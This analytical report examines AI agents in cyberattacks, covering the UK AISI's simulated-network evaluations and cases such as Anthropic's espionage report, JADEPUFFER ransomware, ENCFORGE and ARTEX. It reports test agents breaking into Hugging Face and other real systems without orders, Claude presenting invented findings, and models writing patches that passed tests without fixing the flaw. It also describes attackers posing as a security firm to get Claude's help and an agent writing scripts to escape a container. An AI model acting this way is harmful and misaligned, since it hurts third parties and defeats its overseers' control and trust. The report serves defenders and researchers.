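Microsoft's summary for security chiefs presents the laboratory evidence as two findings. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on an emulated company, with no human help and no defenders present. In the second, which Microsoft calls independent, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

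These are almost certainly the same test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated network called The Last Ones, which has no active defenders. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it. It is unlikely that the same two models also solved another 32-step attack on an undefended network in the same months. Microsoft may have run The Last Ones itself, since AISI announced a partnership with the company in May on testing high-risk capabilities. Even then, both results would depend on one network and whatever is unrealistic about it.

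The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four segments, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A model starts with access to the network, explores it and tries to gain full control. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for Cooling Tower, a second simulation focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

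| Simulation | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview failed in most of their attempts at the attack, although Microsoft writes that the two models "completed" it. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the improvement from three to six could partly be luck.

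The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, including three complete attacks. The seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. But a criminal doesn't always need full control of a network, and an agent that stops at step 18 might already have reached files worth stealing.

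Microsoft calls this stage "full-chain autonomy", but AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, so they didn't have to send a phishing message or break in through a website. They could also set off alarms without consequence, because nobody was there to respond and AISI didn't penalise them for it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had gained access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The kitchen firm, with one office server and nobody watching it, is closer to the test conditions than a bank would be.

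AISI also tracks progress with shorter tasks that each test a narrow skill. It estimates how long a task can be, in a human expert's working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, which run up to 12 hours, so AISI could no longer tell what their limit was.

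### A harder network in December

Microsoft's laboratory evidence was out of date within two months of the report's release. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many standard security practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

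| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Both models cost roughly $10 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is likely above about 74%, a much firmer result than three out of ten.

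The models also did more of the work themselves. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. The agent thus took on part of one of the five jobs, supplying tools.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking switched off, so members of the public could not expect the same results from the released versions. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. Like The Last Ones, Zero Energy therefore does not establish that a model can get into a network from outside. AISI plans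 to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The task was harder because the models had no internet access, so they could not look up a vulnerability or download a tool. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

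Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. This matters a great deal because the attack took a median of 15.4 hours. In the earlier example, security staff needed two hours to cut off an intruder. A similar team would have most of a day to stop this attack if it triggered an alarm early, but the attack's speed would hardly matter if it never triggered one. The test can't show which is more likely.

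Thesis9 also corrects some coverage that compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network. Building the network is a different task from attacking it, so the comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would have taken.

A second evaluator, Irregular, found a smaller difference between the models. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27% on scenarios that require a full attack, including recovery from failures along the way. On Zero Energy, they scored 100% and zero. Zero Energy is a single network that a model either solves or doesn't, so it can make a large improvement look like a change from no ability to complete ability. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

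### When no provider can block misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the models in these tests on servers they control, so they can cut off an attacker or withdraw a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer can't take them back once they are public. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training, and no provider sees their requests.

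Microsoft writes that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks, which agrees with AISI's study of the gap. AISI tests an open-weight model, finds the closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier, in November 2025. On 70 shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In AISI's tests of models released from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

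AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month one because it is based on few simulated networks. The figure also comes from comparing models that could not finish the attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. If the gap stayed at seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview around November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra around June 2027. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

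Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI puts the cost of a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help if the failures are bad luck, but much less if the model lacks the skill for a particular step, because it will tend to get stuck there each time. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

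The gap gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models can carry out a given kind of attack, companies can use those models to find and fix their own weaknesses, and providers can cut off any attacker they notice. Once an open-weight model catches up, potential victims have to stop attackers on their own.

Attackers can already use models weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says that attackers combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Because of these resellers, providers don't fully control access to closed models either.

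### An intrusion that no attacker ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for AI models, without orders from a human attacker. The break-in fits the definition of an autonomous intrusion, but the agents also chose the victim, which the definition leaves to people.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The phrase "after launch" fits these cases badly because people had only launched a test.

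## Intrusions run by AI agents in the real world

Attackers have also deliberately used AI agents to break into real organisations, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody ordered. The hardest thing to establish in the deliberate cases is how much the attackers delegated to the agents.

### The espionage campaign Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts involved and warned the organisations affected. On 13 November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into only a small number of the targets.

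The operators chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude small tasks, so that each request would look harmless. They also told Claude that it worked for a security company and was testing defences. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and collected credentials. Where this succeeded, it copied data and sorted it by likely intelligence value.

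Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as when to move from looking at a system to attacking it and which data to take. Because people made these decisions, the campaign was AI-orchestrated rather than autonomous.

The percentage can make the agent's role look larger than it was. An agent that sends thousands of requests will do most of the work by almost any count of actions, even if a person makes every important decision. Picking the 30 targets, for example, may have taken very few actions, but the campaign could not have happened without it.

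Claude also made mistakes. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as secret discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic had good evidence that the attackers used AI, because it ran the model and could read their exchanges with it. Those exchanges are weaker evidence of what happened inside the victims' networks. A model that wrongly reports finding a working password might also wrongly report a successful break-in, so someone has to check its account against the victims' records.

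Several security researchers complained that outsiders could not make that comparison because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that let other companies look for the same intruder. Some critics suspected that the announcement was marketing. Others doubted that attackers could get so much reliable work out of a model that frustrated legitimate testers. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which at first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. The corrected version described thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

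Investigators often withhold victims' names but commonly publish traces, so the complaint is fair. The campaign is still believable, because Anthropic was admitting that spies had misused its own product, and its account includes the failures. The figure of 80 to 90% deserves less confidence, because nobody outside the company can check it.

### JADEPUFFER

Sysdig published far more detail about its ransomware case. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker, though much of the coverage also uses it for the agent.

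The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, a free program for building applications on language models. The flaw lets a stranger run code on the server without logging in. CISA had listed it as exploited in May 2025, and Paganini (2026) points out in *JADEPUFFER* that a patch had existed for more than a year.

Once inside, the agent searched the server for passwords and for access keys to AI and cloud services. It copied Langflow's own database and opened a file store that still had its factory password. It also set the server to contact the attacker every 30 minutes. Then it moved to the real target, another server that held a company's database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other programs. There it encrypted 1,342 settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

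During the operation, the agent sent more than 600 separate payloads, mostly short programs. None of the techniques was new. One of the Nacos flaws dated from 2021, and another attack relied on a signing key that had been public since 2020. That attack failed because the server used its own key, and the agent gave up on it.

### A correction in 31 seconds

The most detailed evidence that an agent was involved comes from a failed login. The agent had created an administrator account for itself on Nacos, but its first attempt to log in failed, probably because a helper program had not run and the server had stored a blank instead of the scrambled password.

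| Time after the failed login | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | tried a default account and, at the same time, prepared a simpler password |
| 31 seconds | deleted the faulty account and created it again by a different method |
| 42 seconds | logged in successfully |

A person would struggle to read the error, work out the cause and write 15 lines of new code in 31 seconds. An ordinary script could act that fast, but only if its author had foreseen this particular fault. The agent recovered from several unrelated faults in the same way. For example, when it failed to delete a database because other data depended on it, the agent tried again and dealt with the dependency first.

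Clark offers three other pieces of evidence. The payloads contained comments explaining why each step was worthwhile, including which databases offered the best return, and people rarely annotate code they will use once. The agent also acted on ordinary text that someone had planted on the server. The third piece of evidence is the payment address in the ransom note, though Clark describes it as unresolved.

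The planted text is good evidence against a fixed script, which could not have understood it. A person could have understood it, but a person working alone is unlikely to have made the corrections so quickly. Together, the planted text and the speed of the corrections are strong evidence that a model was choosing the steps. An attacker could still have watched the whole session and seen no reason to interrupt.

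The planted text also suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy. Clark mentions that one stolen file ended up in a "jail", a closed-off area where researchers can safely watch an intruder. A decoy would explain how Sysdig recorded so much. But that record is a more reliable guide to what the agent tried than to what happened on the second server. In one comment, the agent wrote that it had already backed up the data it was about to delete, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

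### What people did

Paganini describes the attack as carried out "without humans". But CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* quotes Clark as saying that a person chose the victim, set up the operation and provided its servers, including one meant for stolen data.

A person probably also supplied the password for the victim's database. The agent signed in with full administrator rights, using a password that Sysdig did not see it collect. CyberScoop infers that someone got the password from an earlier break-in, but Clark's own post doesn't identify its origin. The agent might instead have found it in a session that Sysdig didn't record, since the attacker's sessions were spread over weeks.

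With those reservations, JADEPUFFER fits the definition of an autonomous intrusion, which allows people to choose the victim and supply access before launch. Nothing in Sysdig's evidence supports the claim that an AI chose the victim and broke in unaided, though a company that read only the headlines might conclude this.

### The lost key and the payment address

Scholes (2026) gives the main objection to the alarm in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. She quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks the operator's work looked like an amateur's. The operator let the agent encrypt the victim's data without making sure anyone kept the key, and did not provide "their bitcoin address for extortion".

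The criticism about the key is sound, because the agent generated a random key and displayed it once but never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the settings even by paying. That may be slightly too strong, since the agent was evidently reading the output of its commands, and a copy of the key could survive in its session log. An operator this careless might not look for it, though, and even the key would not restore the databases that the agent deleted outright.

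The two accounts seem to contradict each other on the payment details. The summary at the top of Scholes's article lists "no bitcoin address" among the operator's failings, but the ransom note that Clark reproduces contains one. The address is a standard example from the manuals programmers use to learn how Bitcoin works, so it appears many times in language models' training data. It also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, and someone moves each deposit out immediately.

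Clark considers two explanations. The model may have reproduced the example from memory, in which case any payment would go to a stranger. Or the operator may control the wallet and have given the agent its address. Sysdig could not tell which. The second explanation seems much less likely, because two people practically never get the same Bitcoin address by chance, so the operator would have to own the wallet that the manuals use as their example. The operator could also have pasted in the example as a placeholder and forgotten to replace it.

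Walton's wording is therefore more accurate than the summary of it. The note gave a Bitcoin address that probably wasn't the operator's, but it also gave an email address, so a victim who emailed before paying could still have received correct instructions.

The operator's mistakes don't make the attack less worrying for the victim, who lost the data either way. Clark argues that running ransomware now takes little more skill than running an agent, and an operator who forgets the key supports that better than a competent one would. Such mistakes do make the attack less profitable, because victims pay to get their files back and fewer will pay an attacker known for losing keys.

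### ENCFORGE

The attacker returned to the same Langflow server in July, after Sysdig had published its findings. If the server was a decoy, going back to it was careless. But *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a much better tool, ENCFORGE, a finished ransomware program that looks for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models and their training data. Clark estimates that rebuilding one such model costs a company $75,000 to $500,000.

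ENCFORGE also fixes the mistake with the key. It encrypts the file key with a public key, so only someone with the matching private key can recover it. The operator can therefore keep one private key and use it to restore a victim's files after payment. ENCFORGE's ransom note has no Bitcoin address and tells victims to email for instructions. The email address is the same as in the first attack, which is Clark's best evidence that the same operator was responsible. The reuse also suggests that a person chose the address and the model did not make it up.

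During the July session, the agent failed to download ENCFORGE to the server. It was working inside a container, and it spent about five and a half minutes writing scripts to break out to the host machine, each correcting a fault in the one before. Clark counts this as another sign that an agent was at work, and the problem was harder than the failed login.

The agent may have been solving the wrong problem, though. When Sysdig's researchers looked at the attacker's server, the file's name began with a dot that the agent had left out of its request, and requests without the dot found nothing. The agent's final script then tried to copy ENCFORGE out of the container, but the download that should have put it there had failed, so the program may never have run. A person who knew the server would probably have checked the file name first.

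It is unclear who wrote ENCFORGE. The operator may have become more skilled, bought the program or asked a model to write it. Walton commented on 6 July, two weeks before Sysdig described ENCFORGE, and "amateur" fits the second attack less well than the first.

### Storm-3168 and the deleted storage accounts

In early July, Clark told CyberScoop that Sysdig had not seen the operation hit any other victim. On 25 September, Microsoft described another victim, an organisation that used its Azure cloud, in *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026). *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the timeline.

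The intruder had taken over two service principals, the identities that programs use to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. Companies give service principals standing permissions so that routine jobs can run unattended. A program can't answer a login prompt on a phone, so a service principal's stolen credentials are often all an intruder needs to sign in.

| Part of the attack | Duration | What happened |
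|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | nearly 16 hours | more than 300 requests to read what the organisation had |
| Destruction and collection of credentials | 35 minutes | more than 150 operations |
| Main burst of deletions, within those 35 minutes | about 7 minutes | more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts |

The intrusion lasted about 18 hours. The intruder used one service principal to look around and the other to destroy data and search for further credentials. Most of the storage deletions worked, but attempts to delete several databases all failed because the requests used a version of Azure's programming interface that didn't support that type of database.

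These timings are weaker evidence of an agent than Sysdig's record. The reconnaissance averaged about one request every three minutes, which a person could manage. The deletions came about every four seconds, but a short script could work through a list that quickly. The long quiet period before the destruction is also consistent with a person who slept, read the results in the morning and then ordered the deletions.

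The failed database deletions are also evidence against a capable agent. An agent that reads error messages should have been able to notice the wrong version and try another, as the agent in Sysdig's case corrected its own failures. Perhaps this one tried and ran out of time, or perhaps a script was making the deletions. The published timings alone would not establish that an agent drove the attack, but Microsoft says one did, and it had access to far more detail about its own cloud than these figures provide.

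Weizman and Mudi link the activity, which Microsoft tracks as Storm-3168, to JADEPUFFER. In both the Azure attack and the one Sysdig reported, the intruder surveyed the victim's systems, looked for credentials and then destroyed data in a short burst. Many other attackers do the same, so this resemblance alone is weak evidence of a link, though Microsoft may know more. Microsoft calls the Azure attack an evolution of the attacker's methods. That description is slightly odd, because the Azure attack took place in early June and CyberScoop dates the one Sysdig reported to late June.

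Microsoft dates the start of autonomous attacks to July 2026, which is when Sysdig published its findings, not when the attack happened. Both attacks took place in June, before the reporting year ended, so the year's statistics could include them. Two incidents would make no visible difference to the totals, however.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group that used several cooperating AI agents to collect other organisations' credentials on a large scale. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), the whole campaign took less than six hours. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, described it as mass exploitation and expects criminals to favour attacks that move faster than defenders can respond.

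An agent is well suited to collecting credentials from thousands of places, because the group using it can fail at most of them and still get credentials from the rest. JADEPUFFER's agent, by contrast, had to get through a long series of steps against one victim, and a single bad mistake could have ruined the result.

Google also suspects a group linked to China of breaking into companies' cloud accounts to run an open-weight model there at the companies' expense. Anthropic had attackers' prompts to read, but investigators will seldom have them if more attackers run models this way.

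### Microsoft's caution about volume and human direction

In April 2026, Microsoft wrote that a person was typically still in the loop and that fully autonomous AI was not running campaigns. In its October report, Microsoft describes autonomous attacks as a reality, but judges that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remains low and that most complex intrusions still involve meaningful human direction.

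The known cases up to June fit this well, because there were few of them and people chose the victims in both of the best-documented ones. But investigators can count only the intrusions in which they recognised an agent. They recognised JADEPUFFER's because its code was full of explanations and it probably attacked a decoy. An agent that explained less in its code and attacked an ordinary server might have looked like any other intruder.

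"Meaningful" direction can also cover very different amounts of work. The spies Anthropic described approved several stages of each campaign. JADEPUFFER's operator may have done nothing after launch, yet Walton still describes the model as directed by a person, because somebody started it with a purpose. If choosing a victim counts as meaningful human direction, almost every attack will have it, however capable agents become. The claim is more useful if it means that people still make decisions during the intrusion, though JADEPUFFER is then probably an exception.

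The claim about volume came under pressure within three weeks.

### ARTEX and the ConnectWise compromise

ARTEX is a penetration-testing framework that coordinates AI agents running on a model the user chooses. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, published it free on GitHub earlier in 2026. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX can run a whole test, from reconnaissance to data theft, "with little needed human interaction".

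On 21 October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) named Storm-0940 as one of ARTEX's users. Microsoft considers the group aligned with the Chinese government and has traced its activity to 2021. Since September, Storm-0940 had broken into government bodies and companies in fields such as defence, finance and energy. One of its routes was through ConnectWise, which makes software for firms that manage other companies' computers.

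The ConnectWise attack was a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder reaches many victims through one supplier. Suppose the kitchen firm pays an outside service to back up its email. The service needs standing permission to read that email, so anyone who steals the service's credentials can read it too, without needing the bookkeeper's password or sending her a message. The attackers had credentials for ConnectWise's Cloud Backup, which customers had connected to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. ConnectWise shut down several services over the weekend before Microsoft's announcement.

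Microsoft's largest figures provide little information about AI. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX to "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". A tenant is one organisation's area of Microsoft's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes the first figure more clearly as the number of tenants the agents tried to sign in to, so the group did not necessarily get into all of them. At 2,900 attempts a minute, trying each tenant once would take less than 50 seconds.

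Attackers have long used simple scripts to guess passwords at high speed, so the rate is not a sign of an agent either. The rate was probably a peak, because the more than 111,000 failed sign-ins that Microsoft counted on 11 October would take only 38 minutes at that speed. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in an account-locked response, and 48 accounts each received more than 1,000 failed attempts. An attentive intruder would have stopped trying a locked account long before that, so this part of the campaign looks more like a script that kept running than an agent adapting.

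The time needed to gain privileged access is more relevant. In several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding high-level access in under three hours. Gaining that access involves looking around the organisation's systems, finding credentials and deciding where to use them, and agents have an advantage over scripts at these tasks. Microsoft writes that most of the targeting failed, but that the group still gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". Even a low success rate produces many victims when agents can try thousands of organisations with little effort.

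Microsoft identified the group by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations. This match is evidence of who was responsible, but not of how much the AI did. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, checks the AI's role against data from Huntress' own customers. It finds the data consistent with Microsoft's claim and describes the attack as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator".

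Huntress's findings thus support both the role of AI and Microsoft's earlier caution about human direction. The campaign seems to have been AI-orchestrated, like the one Anthropic reported a year before, but on a much larger scale. If people had made four to six decisions for each of the 2,250 tenants, they would have made 9,000 to 13,500 in total. They presumably concentrated on the tenants where something worked, at most a few hundred, and let the attacks on the rest run unattended.

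Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes attackers who ran more than 270 commands in an hour and left behind recognisable strings of text and internal labels. These traces help defenders, but they make growth in agent-run intrusions harder to estimate, because part of the apparent surge may come from the spread of one tool that is unusually easy to recognise.

The surge is unlikely to be only that. Greig reports that other attackers had used ARTEX against financial institutions in South Korea and Japan, and that the security company Zscaler traced attacks with the tool across dozens of industries in several countries. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers a family of similar frameworks. Britain's cybersecurity agency had also seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Microsoft's description of "low" may well have been right for the year to June, but it no longer fit by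 October.

On 8 October, ARTEX's developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and said he would stop publishing it. Stopping keeps improvements from the public, but he can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Searching for exposed secrets

Attackers soon began using ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets as well, according to Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November. These secrets work like passwords for programs. A programmer testing a connection to the company's cloud may type the secret into the code, publish the code and forget the secret is there.

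Automated searches for such secrets long predate AI agents. A conventional scanner can find a string that looks like a secret, but a person then has to work out which application it opens, what that application is allowed to do and whether the result is worth pursuing. According to Microsoft, the agents also did much of this work. After the search, they signed in as the compromised applications and carried out various actions inside the victims' organisations.

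The s1ngularity malware also used AI to look for secrets, but an ordinary script carried out the second phase of the attack. By November 2026, agents were handling both the search and the intrusion that followed. Using agents for both doesn't require a new method of attack. In the Azure case, too, the intruder started with a program's credentials, and a company that had removed unneeded permissions from its applications would have lost less.

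### The cases compared

| Case | What the agent did | What people did | How investigators knew | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign reported by Anthropic, autumn 2025 | most of the technical work, from mapping systems to sorting stolen data | chose about 30 targets and made a few important decisions in each campaign | Anthropic could read the prompts and answers | most of the break-ins; Claude also invented findings |
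| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | searched one server, moved to another, encrypted and deleted data | chose the victim, provided the servers and probably the password | a recording of the commands, probably from a decoy | nobody saved the key; the payment address was probably a stranger's |
| ENCFORGE, July 2026 | wrote scripts to break out of a container | provided the contact address and probably the ransomware | a recording of the commands and a copy of the ransomware | the download, and perhaps the whole attack |
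| Storm-3168, June 2026 | according to Microsoft, drove the attack | unclear; perhaps gave the order to start deleting | activity in Microsoft's own cloud | every database deletion |
| Criminal group reported by Google, 2026 | collected thousands of credentials in under six hours | unclear | Google's investigation | unclear |
| Storm-0940, autumn 2026 | sped up sign-ins and the work after entry | steered the operation | matching internet addresses, and Huntress's data | most of the targeting, often at locked accounts |
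| ARTEX searches for secrets, autumn 2026 | found application secrets and used them inside victims' systems | set the agents to work | Microsoft's monitoring of attackers | unclear |

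## Whether attackers have gained more than defenders

Defenders run AI agents too, mostly to find and fix flaws in their own software. Microsoft nevertheless judges that attackers have gained from AI sooner. Its argument has five steps:

1. AI makes attacks faster and more numerous, but adds no new kinds of attack.
2. Attackers and defenders can use the same technology.
3. Attackers benefit first.
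4. People now discover vulnerabilities faster than they repair them.
5. The number of known but unpatched vulnerabilities will therefore rise sharply for several years before it falls.

The forecast in Microsoft's summary for security chiefs depends on vulnerabilities being found faster than they are fixed. It does not depend on attackers benefiting first, so Microsoft could be right about one of these and wrong about the other.

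### Cheaper attacks of familiar kinds

The known intrusions by AI agents relied on old techniques, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found no new weaknesses behind the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. But a large enough fall in cost can have the same effect as a new method. In the earlier example, an attacker who personalised a million emails by hand would lose about $3 million, so nobody would try it. AI makes the same mailing profitable, so attackers will start sending personalised emails to people who were never worth the effort before.

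Microsoft could reply that the old defences still work, and some do. A sign-in method that doesn't work on fake pages protects the bookkeeper from fifty lures as well as from one. But other defences worked only because attackers were short of time. The kitchen firm was too small to be worth a skilled intruder's time, and a password in an obscure settings file was fairly safe as long as nobody bothered to look for it. Microsoft is right that the methods of attack are old, but AI weakens this kind of protection even without new ones.

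### The same technology, but unequal access

Some defenders have better tools than attackers. A software maker can give a model its source code, while an attacker may have only the compiled program. AI companies also offer their strongest models to selected defenders early. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April by giving partners access to its Mythos model, and in October it merged the project with another programme into three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Attackers who depend on open-weight models are some months behind.

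Defenders also control their own systems, so they can search them openly, change them and switch parts of them off. Flaws are much easier to fix when the person who finds them can also order the repair. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed those issues in systems it runs itself, while other people's open-source projects had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it reported to them. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because an internal "issue" may be as minor as an outdated setting.

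These advantages mostly belong to large technology companies, which are seldom the defenders with the weakest protection. The kitchen firm has no source code for its upload page and no early access to a model. It benefits from defensive AI only when the software's maker finds a flaw and the contractor installs the patch. Attackers can get around some of the restrictions by buying access to closed models from illegal resellers.

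### Why attackers might benefit first

An attacker needs only one success and can tolerate many errors. If a criminal sends an agent that fails 99% of the time after 2,250 companies, it still breaks into about 22 of them, and the failures do him little harm. A company with 2,250 employees might run a defensive agent that is right 99% of the time about whom to lock out. That agent would lock out about 22 innocent people, and the company would probably switch it off.

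Attackers can try a new model the day it comes out, without anyone's approval. A hospital first has to find the money, check what the tool does with patients' data and make sure it won't interrupt treatment.

Repair is also harder than attack in one respect, because a patch has to close every route to the flaw without breaking anything else, while an exploit only has to work once. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, varying the instructions and how freely the models could work. Few of the patches met their standard of blocking all the known ways to exploit the flaw without introducing faulty changes in behaviour. Models often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place.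 Six hard cases can't give a success rate for ordinary flaws, and stronger models have come out since, though they would have to meet the same standard.

The main objection to Microsoft's claim is that defenders seem to have moved first, at least in discovery. In the spring, software makers and researchers were finding hundreds of flaws with AI, while the public record held one well-documented zero-day that criminals had probably found with AI. Microsoft made this case itself in June, less than four months before its yearly report gave attackers the advantage. *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes every vulnerability as having two clocks, one for the defender racing to find it and one for the attacker. It says the attacker's clock had always been ahead, but AI had brought "the moment they switched places".

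The two statements are compatible because the June one is about finding flaws in Microsoft's own code and the October one is about attacks as a whole. An attacker gains from a faster intrusion the same day, but a software maker that finds a flaw early protects nobody until it has written a patch and its customers have installed it. Independent figures for 2025 fit the October claim better, since intruders got data out faster while their victims took slightly longer to notice them, but those figures don't separate AI from other causes. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Microsoft's, that attackers' first gains came from speed and from using flaws that were already public, while defenders' first gains came from discovering new flaws.

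### MDASH

The system behind Microsoft's June post is MDASH, whose agents audit Microsoft's code, debate suspected flaws and try to prove they are real. According to Microsoft, it first indexes the code, studies past changes and maps where an outsider's input could enter. In the last stage, it builds an input meant to trigger the suspected flaw and runs it.

MDASH uses different models for different tasks. If one model flags a possible flaw and another can't refute it, MDASH treats the finding as more credible. Human experts add knowledge that the models lack. For one Windows component, they wrote an extension that can build a valid log file, because opening such a file is the only way to trigger many of the suspected flaws there.

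One of the flaws was in the Windows service that negotiates keys for encrypted connections. Two parts of the program held the address of the same piece of memory, and each released it as though no other part were using it. The code was spread across six files, so reading any single file would not have revealed the mistake. One of those files contained code that handled the same situation correctly, and the contrast with the faulty code revealed the flaw.

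| Test of MDASH | Result |
|---|---|
| Private driver with 21 planted flaws | all 21 found, no false alarms |
| Old flaws in a Windows logging component | 96% of 28 |
| Old flaws in a Windows networking component | 7 of 7 |
| CyberGym, a public test with 1,507 known flaws, in May | 88.45% |
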